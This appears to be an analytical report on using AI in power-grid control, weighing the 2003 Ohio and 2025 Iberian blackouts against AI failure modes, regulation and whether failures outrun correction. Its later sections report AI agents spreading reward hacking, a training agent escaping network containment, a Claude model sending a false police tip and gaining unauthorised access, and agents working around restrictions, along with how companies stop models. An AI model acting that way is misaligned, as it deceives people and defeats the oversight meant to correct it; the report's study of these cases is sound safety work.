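In North America, the rules mostly apply to grid companies, not to AI itself. NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association, but it is not binding. NERC's mandatory standards apply whatever software a company uses. Certified operators must staff the control room, and companies must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Companies must also secure any computer system whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A company could meet these standards with a learned model in its control room, provided that people remained responsible for the grid.

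The European Union regulates the software more directly. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Broadly, a safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Developers of such systems must manage risks, document how the system works, keep automatic logs and test its accuracy and robustness. They must also design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it. The logs would address the complaint that utilities cannot reconstruct what an AI system did.

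None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, announced on 29 June that it had adopted the change (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*).

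It is unclear which grid tools the Act will cover. A program that automatically switches lines to prevent overloads looks like a safety component. A solar forecast probably isn't one, and an advisory tool could be, depending on whether its purpose is to save money or to keep the grid secure. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A conventional program with full control of a substation could therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to a learned program doing the same job.

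## Whether AI would have prevented either blackout, and what failures it could add

AI could plausibly have prevented the 2003 blackout by showing FirstEnergy's operators what was happening on their grid, but much simpler software could have done the same. In Spain in 2025, a warning would have helped only if it came before the final minute, because after that hardly any of the equipment for lowering the voltage could act in time.

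### Ohio: how software could have revealed the alarm failure

FirstEnergy's alarm program delivered its last alarm at 14:14. According to NERC, scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived over the next 90 minutes. Suppose the usual number was 40, or one every 2.25 minutes. If alarms arrive at random, the probability of receiving none for T minutes is

e^(−T/2.25),

which is 1.2 per cent for 10 minutes and 0.014 per cent for 20. A program that issued a warning after 10 silent minutes would raise seven or eight false alarms a day. One that waited 20 minutes would raise a false alarm about every 11 days, and it would have alerted the operators at 14:34, half an hour before the first main line failed. Real alarms come in bursts and slow down at night, so a model that had learned the usual pattern for each hour might have done better.

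A heartbeat check would have been faster and needs no statistics. In this check, a small program feeds a test event into the alarm system every minute and confirms that an alarm comes out. It would have exposed the failure by about 14:16.

The telephone calls are a better argument for AI. At 14:32, the neighbouring utility, AEP, asked about a line trip that did not appear in FirstEnergy's alarm log. A language model with access to both the call and the log could have pointed out the contradiction 33 minutes before the first main line failed. Unlike a heartbeat check, which detects only the fault it was designed for, a model that compares reports might also detect faults nobody had foreseen.

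It is uncertain whether a model would have drawn the right conclusion. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models, without calculators or other tools, on 200 questions about power grids. Forty tested whether a model would question a premise, such as an unreliable report that part of a network had been cut off. GPT-5.4, the best of the ten, got 35 of the 40 right, while the average was 55 per cent. FirstEnergy's operators relied on a false premise of this kind when they took the absence of alarms to mean that there was no problem. Newer models may do better, but the test questions put all the evidence in one place, whereas the clues in Ohio were scattered over an hour of calls to several people.

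An AI tool would also have needed the right data. One that sorted the alarm program's messages would have received none after 14:14. At MISO, the regional coordinator, the analysis tools were still in development and lacked the status of an important line, so a machine-learning model using the same data would probably have made the same error.

Automatic contingency analysis would have given a later but more specific warning. NERC concluded that running it every 5 to 15 minutes would have alerted FirstEnergy that its grid was weakened after the first main line failed. Operators would have had that warning by about 15:21, which was 45 minutes before the Sammis-Star line tripped. The technology was established in 2003, and FirstEnergy owned a version of it.

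### Would the operators have believed a machine?

FirstEnergy's operators dismissed AEP's second call, at 15:19, even though AEP had confirmation from the substation. They rejected it because their own alarm system was silent. They trusted that system over AEP's report, so a warning on their own screens might have persuaded them more easily than a call from a neighbouring utility did.

At AEP, by contrast, the equipment correctly recorded the trip, but staff decided the record was spurious after FirstEnergy denied the problem. *In Automation We Trust* (2020) describes how too little reliance on automation may have contributed to the *Costa Concordia* shipwreck, in which the captain left the automated course. It also describes how relying on automation too much may have contributed to the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, after an altimeter failed.

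People also base their trust in a tool on how often it has been right. If a tool gives one false warning a week and a real emergency occurs once in ten years, operators will see about 520 false warnings for each real one. FirstEnergy had already stopped running contingency analysis automatically because it caused problems.

The content of the warning would therefore have mattered a great deal. An operator could easily check "No alarms since 14:14" by opening a display and comparing it with the log, whereas "High risk of blackout" would give them nothing to check. NERC thought that knowing about the alarm failure would also have made the operators more receptive to information from their neighbours.

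A credible warning at 14:34, or even 15:21, would probably have given FirstEnergy's operators time to respond, though they would still have had to improvise because the company had no specific criteria for declaring an emergency. The case for AI in Ohio is modest, since a heartbeat check and routine contingency analysis would have given much the same warnings at lower cost.

### Spain: predicting a cascade and stopping it

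In the University of the Built Environment's *How AI could have stopped the 2025 Iberian blackout*, Mahmoud Dhimish, who leads the university's new degree in renewable energy and AI, argues that engineers need to build algorithms that detect voltage fluctuations early and stabilise the grid in real time. The article advertises the degree, but many people would find its claim plausible. Detecting fluctuations requires measurements and a model of the grid, while stabilising the grid also requires equipment that will respond to a command.

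Spain had little such equipment. Most of its renewable plants did not respond to voltage, and even a perfect warning at 12:32:00 would have left operators only 57 seconds to connect shunt reactors by hand. Automatic switching might have changed the outcome, but it would have required new switching equipment, which a simple voltage-triggered rule could have operated.

Albustami and Taha tested software that looked for the cheapest combination of actions by fast equipment that would keep the voltage at every plant's relay below its trip setting. On three simulated test grids, 60 possible events threatened to push at least one relay to its limit. The software found sufficient actions for 34 of them, and when the pair simulated those actions, no plant tripped within a second. Plants tripped later in six of the 34 cases, but recalculating the actions for a two-second period prevented this.

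In most of the other cases, the voltage jumped past a relay's limit before any device could respond. In one case, it reached the limit within 5 milliseconds, but the fastest device needed 20 milliseconds to start. A faster computer could not have helped these plants, which needed either more margin between their normal voltage and their trip settings or relays that waited longer before tripping.

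### A test of prediction without AI

Albustami and Taha's screening method is not AI. It uses equations for the grid, its controls and its relays, and nothing in it learns from examples. For each possible event, it divides the voltage rise predicted at every relay by that relay's remaining margin:

score = predicted rise / margin.

A score of 1 or more means the relay reaches its limit. The method then adds the effect of losing that plant and recalculates the other scores, repeating this until no remaining score reaches 1. In the earlier example, three plants are 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 kilovolts below their limits, and each trip adds 2 kilovolts. After the initial trip, the plant closest to its limit scores 2/1.5 = 1.33. Its loss raises the next plant's score to 4/3.5 = 1.14, and that plant's loss raises the last one's to 6/5.5 = 1.09. The method would predict all three trips before any of them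 happened.

The main test used 53 possible events on the 2,000-bus grid described earlier, with several starting conditions and two relay delays, for 318 runs in total. The pair compared each prediction with a full simulation. In 77 runs, the event caused at least one further plant to trip. The method flagged all 77 and raised four false alarms among the other 241 runs, or 1.7 per cent.

The method was less selective when the pair made the grid more like Spain's. With 74 possible events and relays that waited one second, it flagged all 33 dangerous events but also 11 of 39 safe ones, or 28 per cent. It also flagged the remaining two events, which the pair did not score because the simulations stopped early, bringing the total to 46. An operator could hardly prepare separately for 46 dangers, but such a long list would have shown that the whole region was fragile.

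Speed was another limit. Checking the 74 events took 220 seconds on one processor core, but in Spain only 84 seconds passed between 12:32:00 and the loss of the last link. The method would therefore have had to run during the calm that began at 12:22, which left time for two complete checks on one core. More cores would shorten each check.

The most serious obstacle is data, because the method needs each relay's setting, the voltage it measures, its delay and the equipment it disconnects. Operators can measure the voltage or calculate it from the transformer's ratio and the plant's power. On four smaller or simpler test grids, Albustami and Taha counted how many of 185 events the method could certify as safe, meaning that no further plant would trip.

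| What the operator knows about the voltage at the relays | Plants with too little data to judge | Events certified safe, of 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurements | None | 110 |
| Exact transformer ratio and the plant's measured power | None | 61 |
| Exact transformer ratio, but not the plant's power | 79 per cent | 0 |
| Transformer ratio to within 2.5 per cent, but not the plant's power | 98 per cent | 0 |
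| Transmission voltage only | 98 per cent | 0 |

Uncertainty of 1 percentage point in the relay settings removed nearly every certificate on three of these grids, and Spain's operators lacked such precise information for many plants. The pair also tested the method only against simulations built from the same models it used, so the tests could not reveal where those models differ from a real grid.

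A learned method would be an improvement if it could handle some of these gaps. It might estimate hidden relay settings from past disconnections. For example, if a plant stayed connected at 425 kilovolts and tripped at 431, its effective setting probably lies between them. It might also produce results in milliseconds, or suggest dangerous events that nobody had put on the list. But it would also have to catch every danger that the existing method catches. Even 77 detections without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs were variations on one grid.

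Training data would be hard to find. Overvoltage blackouts are rare, and Digital Substation reports that Spain had too few synchronised measurements for investigators to fully reconstruct the earlier oscillations. Developers would have to train mainly on simulations, but the expert panel's static models missed most of the voltage rise near Granada.

### The strongest case for AI

These limits apply to a tool added to the grid as it was in 2025. The case for AI is stronger if engineers also give it better measurements and equipment to control. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* argues that such a system could continuously analyse data ranging from weather to demand and detect warnings that people miss. It also notes that grid operators lack a detailed picture of how close they are to a blackout. The Iberian collapse supports this, since the screen looked normal at 12:32:00.

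One reason to want help from AI is the number of possible failures. A grid with 2,000 elements has 2,000 possible single losses but 1,999,000 possible pairs. At 0.02 seconds per calculation, checking every pair would take one processor about 11 hours. If a model ranked the pairs by danger, operators could run the full calculations on the worst ones first. Ranking without machine learning already works well on small lists of events. On Albustami and Taha's test grids, simulating the top-ranked 31 per cent of events was enough to find every dangerous one.

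AI could also coordinate more devices than any operator could. In one of their simulations, renewable plants prevented 17 trips within a second by absorbing an extra 67 megavolt-amperes reactive in total, less than 3 per cent of what they could have supplied. A person could not calculate and send those commands in time. The number of devices that could help will grow greatly as more homes and businesses install batteries and solar panels.

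Learned controllers can react quickly too. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) tested one on simulated generators after short circuits. The controller steadied them in under 3 seconds after two of the simpler faults but took 31 seconds on average after the hardest fault in its training set. A conventional central controller succeeded in every trial, but it took 43 seconds on average and needed data from the whole grid.

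Language models are much slower. Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, found that a language model took 20 to 30 seconds per step, while the power-flow calculation it requested took 0.02 seconds. During the 27 seconds of the Iberian cascade, such an agent would have completed about one step.

Fixed rules may work as well as AI for the fastest control actions. In a simulation of the Iberian collapse, local voltage regulation at the renewable plants prevented every plant trip, and it needs no AI or communication link. AI seems more useful in the minutes and hours before such fast action is needed, when it could choose settings for thousands of local controllers, identify regions with too little margin and recommend which plants to run.

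### Which added failures have evidence behind them

More AI in grid control would also add new kinds of failure, or new versions of old ones. Some of these failures have happened on real grids with conventional equipment, but the evidence that AI fails in the same ways comes from simulations, written questions and experiments in other fields.

| Failure | Conventional equipment on real grids | AI |
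|---|---|---|
| A tool fails silently | Shown in Ohio in 2003 | Shown on a simulated grid |
| A controller meets conditions it was not built for | Shown by load shedding in Spain in 2025 | Partly shown on simulated grids |
| One error affects many control rooms | Many utilities ran software with the same bug, but it is known to have disabled alarms only at FirstEnergy | Inferred, with one supporting result from a simulated grid |
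| Controllers react to one another | Shown by the relay trips in Spain | Inferred |
| Operators rely too much on a tool | Shown in Ohio in 2003 | Inferred from experiments in other fields |

### Tools that fail silently

An AI tool can stop working, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did, and a heartbeat check would detect that. It can also keep running and produce a confident report that omits the most important danger. This report looks the same to the operator as one from a healthy grid.

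Konjicija and Peleš gave four language-model agents a simulated grid with 200 buses and asked them to find the most critical single line outages. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ran their calculations with conventional grid software. All four identified the outage that would raise costs most, by 21.6 per cent. But for two other outages, the software found no way to supply everyone within the grid's limits, which can mean a blackout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed both, and the others each missed one.

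The agents had stopped searching too soon, after using between 7 and 18 of their 20 rounds. The grid had only 246 lines and transformers, so a simple program that tried each outage in turn would have found both dangers. The instructions also mentioned cost before feasibility, and Konjicija and Peleš think this led the agents to prioritise cost. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) now measures whether agents stop early and whether they have evidence for their claims.

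Missing data can also cause silent errors. In *PS-HalluBench*, the ten models answered 78 per cent of questions correctly when they had enough information, but recognised when they lacked it only 41 per cent of the time. Even GPT-5.4 answered only 25 of 40 questions correctly when it had to identify broken operating limits. Chowdhury and colleagues found that access to a power-flow solver and verified network data improved its results considerably, so a well-designed tool should make fewer such errors than a model working alone.

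Engineers could test for silent errors by regularly giving the tool a copy of the grid with a known danger added. If the tool doesn't report the danger, operators know not to trust its other results. FirstEnergy's computer staff skipped the equivalent test after restarting their server in 2003.

### Conditions missing from training

A learned controller still acts in situations unlike any in its training, and its actions may be harmful. The Iberian collapse shows how this might happen. A controller that observes only line loading, as Zetto and colleagues recommend, would have had no information about the rising voltage on 28 April 2025. If it had also learned to reduce line loading, it might have favoured reconnecting lines, a step that helped raise the voltage in Spain that day. This is an inference from the controller's design, because the tests did not include an overvoltage cascade.

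*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested milder changes by altering the measurements that a learned controller received on a simulated 14-bus grid. How long the controller kept the grid running varied significantly with the kind of disturbance, and errors in some measurements were more likely to affect the controller than errors in others. A broken sensor or a cyberattack could therefore matter more at one substation than at another.

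Standard learning methods also perform poorly on larger grids, even when they train on the same grid they later control. In *RL2Grid* (2025), one common method averaged 74 per cent survival on a 14-bus grid but 7 per cent on a 118-bus grid. Newer controllers do much better by simulating each action before taking it. This protects against unfamiliar conditions only if the simulation includes the relevant physics. A simulation that leaves out voltage, for example, would also show the reconnected lines as safe.

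*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* used a stricter test, keeping three of its eight faults out of the training data. But a new short circuit on a familiar grid differs less from the training data than a new kind of collapse would.

### One error in many control rooms

In 2003, AEP, MISO and PJM used different tools from FirstEnergy's, and each knew something that FirstEnergy did not. This variety gave the region several chances to notice the problem. If every control room had used the same AI model, they might all have missed it.

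Suppose each of three control rooms has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking a particular danger. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it with a probability of

0.05³ = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. If they use the same model on the same data and always make the same errors, the probability is 5 per cent, or 1 in 20.

Many other utilities used the same alarm software as FirstEnergy, but the bug appeared so rarely that it was unlikely to disable several control rooms at once. If utilities shared an AI model that misclassified a certain pattern of voltages, it could make that error in every control room monitoring the same disturbance.

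Buying models from different companies may not solve this. In Konjicija and Peleš's test, all four agents missed the same outage, though different companies had trained their models. The agents had the same instructions and grid summary, and they probably did not search far enough down the same ranked list of lines. One missed outage on one grid is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that a second check is worth more when it uses a different method, such as an exhaustive calculation.

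### Controllers that react to one another

Two controllers can each work well alone and cause trouble together. Suppose the voltage is above its target by an amount e, and each of n controllers makes a correction of g × e without allowing for the others. After one round, the remaining error is

(1 − ng)e.

With g = 0.5, one controller halves the error and two remove it. With four, an error of 2 kilovolts becomes −2, then 2 again, and keeps alternating. With five, the error grows from 2 to −3 and then to 4.5, so the controllers together make the voltage unstable even though none has malfunctioned.

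Engineers have dealt with such problems for decades, for example by building delays into transformers that adjust their own ratios. Learned controllers make these problems harder to manage because nobody has written down how each controller will respond, and a software update can change that response. A controller trained in a simulator where neighbouring controllers never adapt may also behave badly when they do. The danger would be greatest if competing companies installed fast controllers on thousands of batteries without testing them together.

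The Iberian collapse shows how quickly automatic devices can trigger one another. Those devices were simple relays, and it is still an inference that learned controllers could cascade in a similar way.

### Operators who rely on the tool

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine cannot. Those people then get less practice, but have to take over when conditions are worst. They also need time to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over from a failed AI tool during a grid emergency may not have that long.

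Later research supports the concern about trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how users of automated systems overlook problems that the system fails to flag and follow its incorrect advice. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. *In Automation We Trust* adds that wrong advice can lead analysts to abandon a correct judgement.

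Labelling data is very different from running a grid. Grid operators have years of training and are accountable for the result, and the *International AI Safety Report* says the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a more realistic setting, a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One group received AI suggestions about the cause of a coming failure and how to respond, while the other worked from written procedures. The same design could test over-reliance in grid control if the participants were trained grid operators and some of the suggestions were wrong.

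Over-reliance on an AI tool could make the worst emergencies harder to handle even if the tool saves time on average. Suppose operators have 40 minutes to save a grid and need 30 without the tool. With a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, they need 10 minutes when it is right but 50 when it is wrong, because they follow its advice first and are out of practice. The average falls from 30 minutes to 12, but operators now run out of time in one emergency out of 20, which never happened without the tool.

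Grid operators do not yet face much of this risk from AI. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues described AI advice in transmission control rooms as still in its infancy. But operators can come to rely on AI more without any formal change in authority. A New York audit of how utilities use AI has already warned of "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Regular drills with the tool switched off would keep operators in practice, and drills in which it gives wrong advice would show whether they still check it.

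## Whether the blackouts show that AI failures could outrun correction

None of the AI failures described so far requires a system with aims of its own, which might seem reassuring. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns persistent goals, which a system keeps pursuing over time and across situations, even when people try to stop it. Such goals would give the system a reason to hide its faults and resist shutdown. On this view, failures in a system without them are ordinary faults, which people notice and fix by switching the system off, repairing it and restarting it.

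The view is right that repair is easier when nothing opposes it. But correction also takes time, and a lack of goals does nothing to slow a failure down. The reply can be written as an argument:

1. In tightly coupled systems, some failures do their damage before people can act.
2. People will give AI control in such systems.
3. Other safeguards will not reliably stop these failures.
4. Therefore, AI without persistent goals can still cause severe harm that nobody corrects in time.

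The conclusion is only that AI failures could happen faster than they can be corrected, and one convincing case is nearly enough to support it. In the Iberian blackout, relays, which have no goals, acted faster than the operators in Spain could respond. Showing that such failures are likely would also require knowing whether the failures that are too fast for people are the same ones that safeguards miss.

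Suppose AI systems cause ten dangerous failures a year, two of them too fast for people to stop, and safeguards miss 5 per cent of the ten. If speed makes no difference to the safeguards, the number that gets past both is

10 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1 a year,

or one in ten years. If the safeguards miss only fast failures, it is 0.5 a year, or one every two years. Spain's collapse had this kind of overlap. High voltage made plants trip too quickly for operators to respond, and it was also the condition in which load shedding does harm.

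### Versions of the argument

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) applies Perrow's theory of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems to AI, and argues that even narrow AI applications often work within opaque networks, where failures can spread quickly and are hard to contain or even detect in time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) adds that automation can tighten the coupling, because it speeds up actions and removes the slack in which people could intervene. One of its examples is a 2007 software fault that disabled navigation and some communications on eight F-22 fighter jets as they crossed the international date line. The jets got back by following their refuelling tankers, a simple fallback that didn't depend on the faulty software.

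Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, expect the coupling to come from AI systems that interact directly with one another. They conclude that a major accident is only a matter of time. That is true of any risk that stays constant. At 1 per cent a year, the probability of at least one accident in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent,

and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if people learned enough from small failures to cut the yearly risk by a tenth each year, all the future risks together would add up to no more than 1 / 0.1 = 10 per cent. Whether an accident is inevitable therefore depends on how quickly people learn, which Perrow's two properties do not settle.

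*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023) puts more weight on poor understanding. Nuclear reactors still have accidents, even though engineers have a well-established theory of how they work and test the parts rigorously. AI developers have no comparable theory, and their industry has looser standards.

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is often cited for a similar worry, but only half of it fits this argument. The essay describes a rapid cascade of automation failures, but the systems in it seek influence, which is a persistent goal. The half that fits doesn't require AI with such a goal. Institutions use AI to pursue what they can measure, such as reported crime, while what they care about gets worse. People lose control gradually because the measurements keep looking good. This failure outruns correction because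 it is hard to see, as FirstEnergy's alarm failure was for most of an afternoon.

### The case that people will stay in control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous, and they think companies have good commercial reasons to avoid systems they can't control. In their view, people can also keep control through monitoring, limited permissions and devices that shut a system down when it leaves its normal range, without having to approve every action.

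Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption has not been slow. Doctors, lawyers and programmers began using language models for serious work without waiting for their institutions' approval.

The two blackouts partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Automatic separation, the kind of control they have in mind, kept the Iberian collapse out of most of France. The blackouts give less support to their commercial argument. Power companies had strong reasons to avoid a blackout, yet FirstEnergy ran an alarm system that had failed before, and Spanish companies and regulators tolerated rising disconnections for years. No single company would have borne most of the cost of a collapse, but each would have had to pay for its own precautions.

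Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Such an organisation would help more with slow failures like Ohio's in 2003 than with fast ones like Spain's in 2025.

### Were the failures too fast for people?

The Iberian cascade took 27 seconds, which supports the first premise well. The Ohio case supports it less, because operators had an hour that they did not use. Ohio still matters to the wider argument, because operators who cannot see a system's condition can have as little useful time to respond as they would in a fast failure.

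However, a failure that is too fast to stop may do most of its damage slowly. The Iberian cascade disconnected the peninsula in seconds, but the harm accumulated over the hours people spent without power. If operators had restored the grid in one hour instead of about 15, the same cascade would have done far less harm.

A blackout can do permanent harm even if the grid is fully restored. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

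### Will people give AI control?

The blackouts show why people might give AI control of the grid, but neither involved AI, so they can't show directly that people will. Grid companies let relays operate circuit breakers without human approval because people are too slow to clear a short circuit, and fast voltage control leaves no time for approval either. The pressure to remove human approval is greatest where people have the least time to correct a mistake.

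That pressure favours automation in general, including fixed rules, not just AI. Learned controllers for transmission grids are still mostly confined to simulation, so Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption has been correct there so far.

AI companies have moved faster with their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company contains its most advanced models. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, and models in training take many actions that no person reviews individually. Shared files and networks can couple these agents to one another, although they do not run power plants.

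### Would other safeguards fail too?

Some safeguards failed in each blackout, including FirstEnergy's backup server in 2003 and Spain's load shedding in 2025. But both blackouts stopped spreading where other safeguards worked or the network was strong enough to withstand the disturbance, and most of the cascades that Dobson and colleagues studied stopped after one generation of outages.

The claim that safeguards do "not reliably" contain failures is therefore true if it means "not always", which is enough for the argument. Showing that they do "not usually" contain failures would require a count of all the failures they did contain, and a list of famous blackouts leaves those out.

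Engineers also knew of better safeguards than the ones in place. Ohio had no automatic load shedding for low voltage, and Spain's rules kept renewable plants from regulating voltage. So the blackouts show what can get past the safeguards companies had installed, but provide little evidence about the best ones available. The installed ones may be the better guide to AI. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) finds that people detect AI incidents too late and that the capacity to respond exists only on paper. Spain's full restoration procedure had some of the same weakness, because nobody had ever tested it.

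### Stopping, recovering and preventing

"Correction" can mean stopping a failure in progress, recovering from it or preventing the next one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes a systems-safety approach and draws a related distinction between redesigning a system to remove a hazard and adding controls that return it to a normal state.

| Blackout | Stopping it | Recovering | Preventing another |
|---|---|---|---|
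| North America, 2003 | Operators had time but did not | Hours for most customers, up to four days in parts of the United States | Mandatory standards took effect after almost four years |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Operators had no time in the final minute | About 15.5 hours for Spain's transmission grid | A new voltage service began after more than ten months |

Both grids were difficult to repair, even though nothing in either system was acting to prevent it. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid failed. The bug in FirstEnergy's alarm software took about eight weeks to find, which shows that complexity can hide a fault even when the system has no goal of concealing it.

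An AI system's lack of persistent goals therefore does little to help operators stop a fast failure, since even a system that obeys every command can do its damage in 27 seconds. It helps much more with recovery. Restoration took many hours of trial and error, and it would have been far harder if something on the grid had kept undoing the operators' work. The reassuring view and the reply to it can both be true, because the first is mostly about recovery and the second is mostly about stopping the failure.

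Preventing the next failure depends mainly on people. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how staff at Three Mile Island improvised workarounds for small anomalies for years, until the workarounds became standard practice. The accident happened even though the organisation had information about the danger. Similarly, when FirstEnergy had trouble with its automatic contingency analysis, it went back to running the tool by hand. A company could also work around an AI system's repeated small errors, and no property of the AI would prevent that.

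### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Experiments show that misbehaviour can cascade among AI agents without any lasting aim behind it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

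Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each to see how far its cheating would spread. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether that code had been accepted or rejected. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. Cheating by one agent made cheating by its neighbours more likely, just as one failure in a grid cascade makes further failures nearby more likely.

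An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in a shared record where other agents could copy them. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there, 59 cheated themselves. This obvious safeguard worked as designed but did not contain the problem, and load shedding in Spain had a comparable flaw.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. Vaid concludes that a warning has to arrive before the system accepts the work, although the experiment varied the label on the cheat, not the timing of the warning. Such a deadline would resemble the one for intervening on a grid.

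Recovery was much easier than stopping the spread. When the network agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. The figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, so clearing the conversation removed most of the habit.

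The results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The networks also used a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Scattering such agents through a network might stop cheating from spreading, much as strong transmission lines helped stop the 2003 cascade.

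### How quickly companies stop their own AI

OpenAI now has a central system for stopping models on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay exists because the computers briefly store the result of each permission check, and the company is trying to eliminate it. The models also stop if the system itself fails. By contrast, when FirstEnergy's alarm system failed in 2003, operators saw no alarms, just as they would have if the grid had been running normally.

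Those 35 seconds leave out much of the response, as a case from two months earlier shows. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞. Most of the delay came after the review began, when it took about two and a half hours for the job to stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, so a faster switch might have saved part of that time.

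The Next Web (2026) had reported earlier that month that OpenAI's responders pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Grid operators in 2003 also had 30 minutes to return the system to a secure state. If OpenAI's rule covered the September job, the job ran about two hours past the limit.

Other failures took far longer to come to light. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that in August it had found an incident from January in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to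 another organisation's system.

| Case | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Iberian cascade | First major trip to loss of the last link | 27 seconds |
| OpenAI's Control Room | Decision to intervene to end of model output | Up to 35 seconds |
| Ohio, 2003 | First main line loss to loss of Sammis-Star | 60 minutes |
| OpenAI's training job | First outside contact to stop | Up to about 2 hours 50 minutes |
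| False police tip | Tip to notification of the police | 81 days |
| Unauthorised access by a Claude model | Incident to discovery | About 7 months |

Even the fastest of these responses is too slow for the grid. A 35-second stop ordered at the moment of the Granada trip would have taken effect 8 seconds after Spain lost its last link. The response to the September job took longer than the time between FirstEnergy's alarm failure and the loss of the Sammis-Star line.

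The comparison is unfair to the AI companies in one respect, because their failures did not cascade. The police website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it, so an 81-day delay did little harm. The 81 days also include any time Anthropic waited after discovering the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this group of cases minimal. A slow response matters only when the time available to respond is short, and nobody has measured that time in these cases.

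An AI system that controls a grid would be harder to stop safely than a training job, which can sit idle without harm, because a grid needs control at every moment. If the system were holding down the voltage at hundreds of plants, stopping its output would remove that control, much as each trip in Spain removed some of the grid's absorption of reactive power. Operators would need a tested substitute ready to take over at once, such as fixed voltage rules in each plant.

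The models in these cases were also not entirely passive. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours it reported "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This effort ends with the task, so it is not a persistent goal, but it can defeat a safeguard while the task lasts. Even so, people have corrected such systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access.

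### What would make an AI failure harder to undo than a blackout

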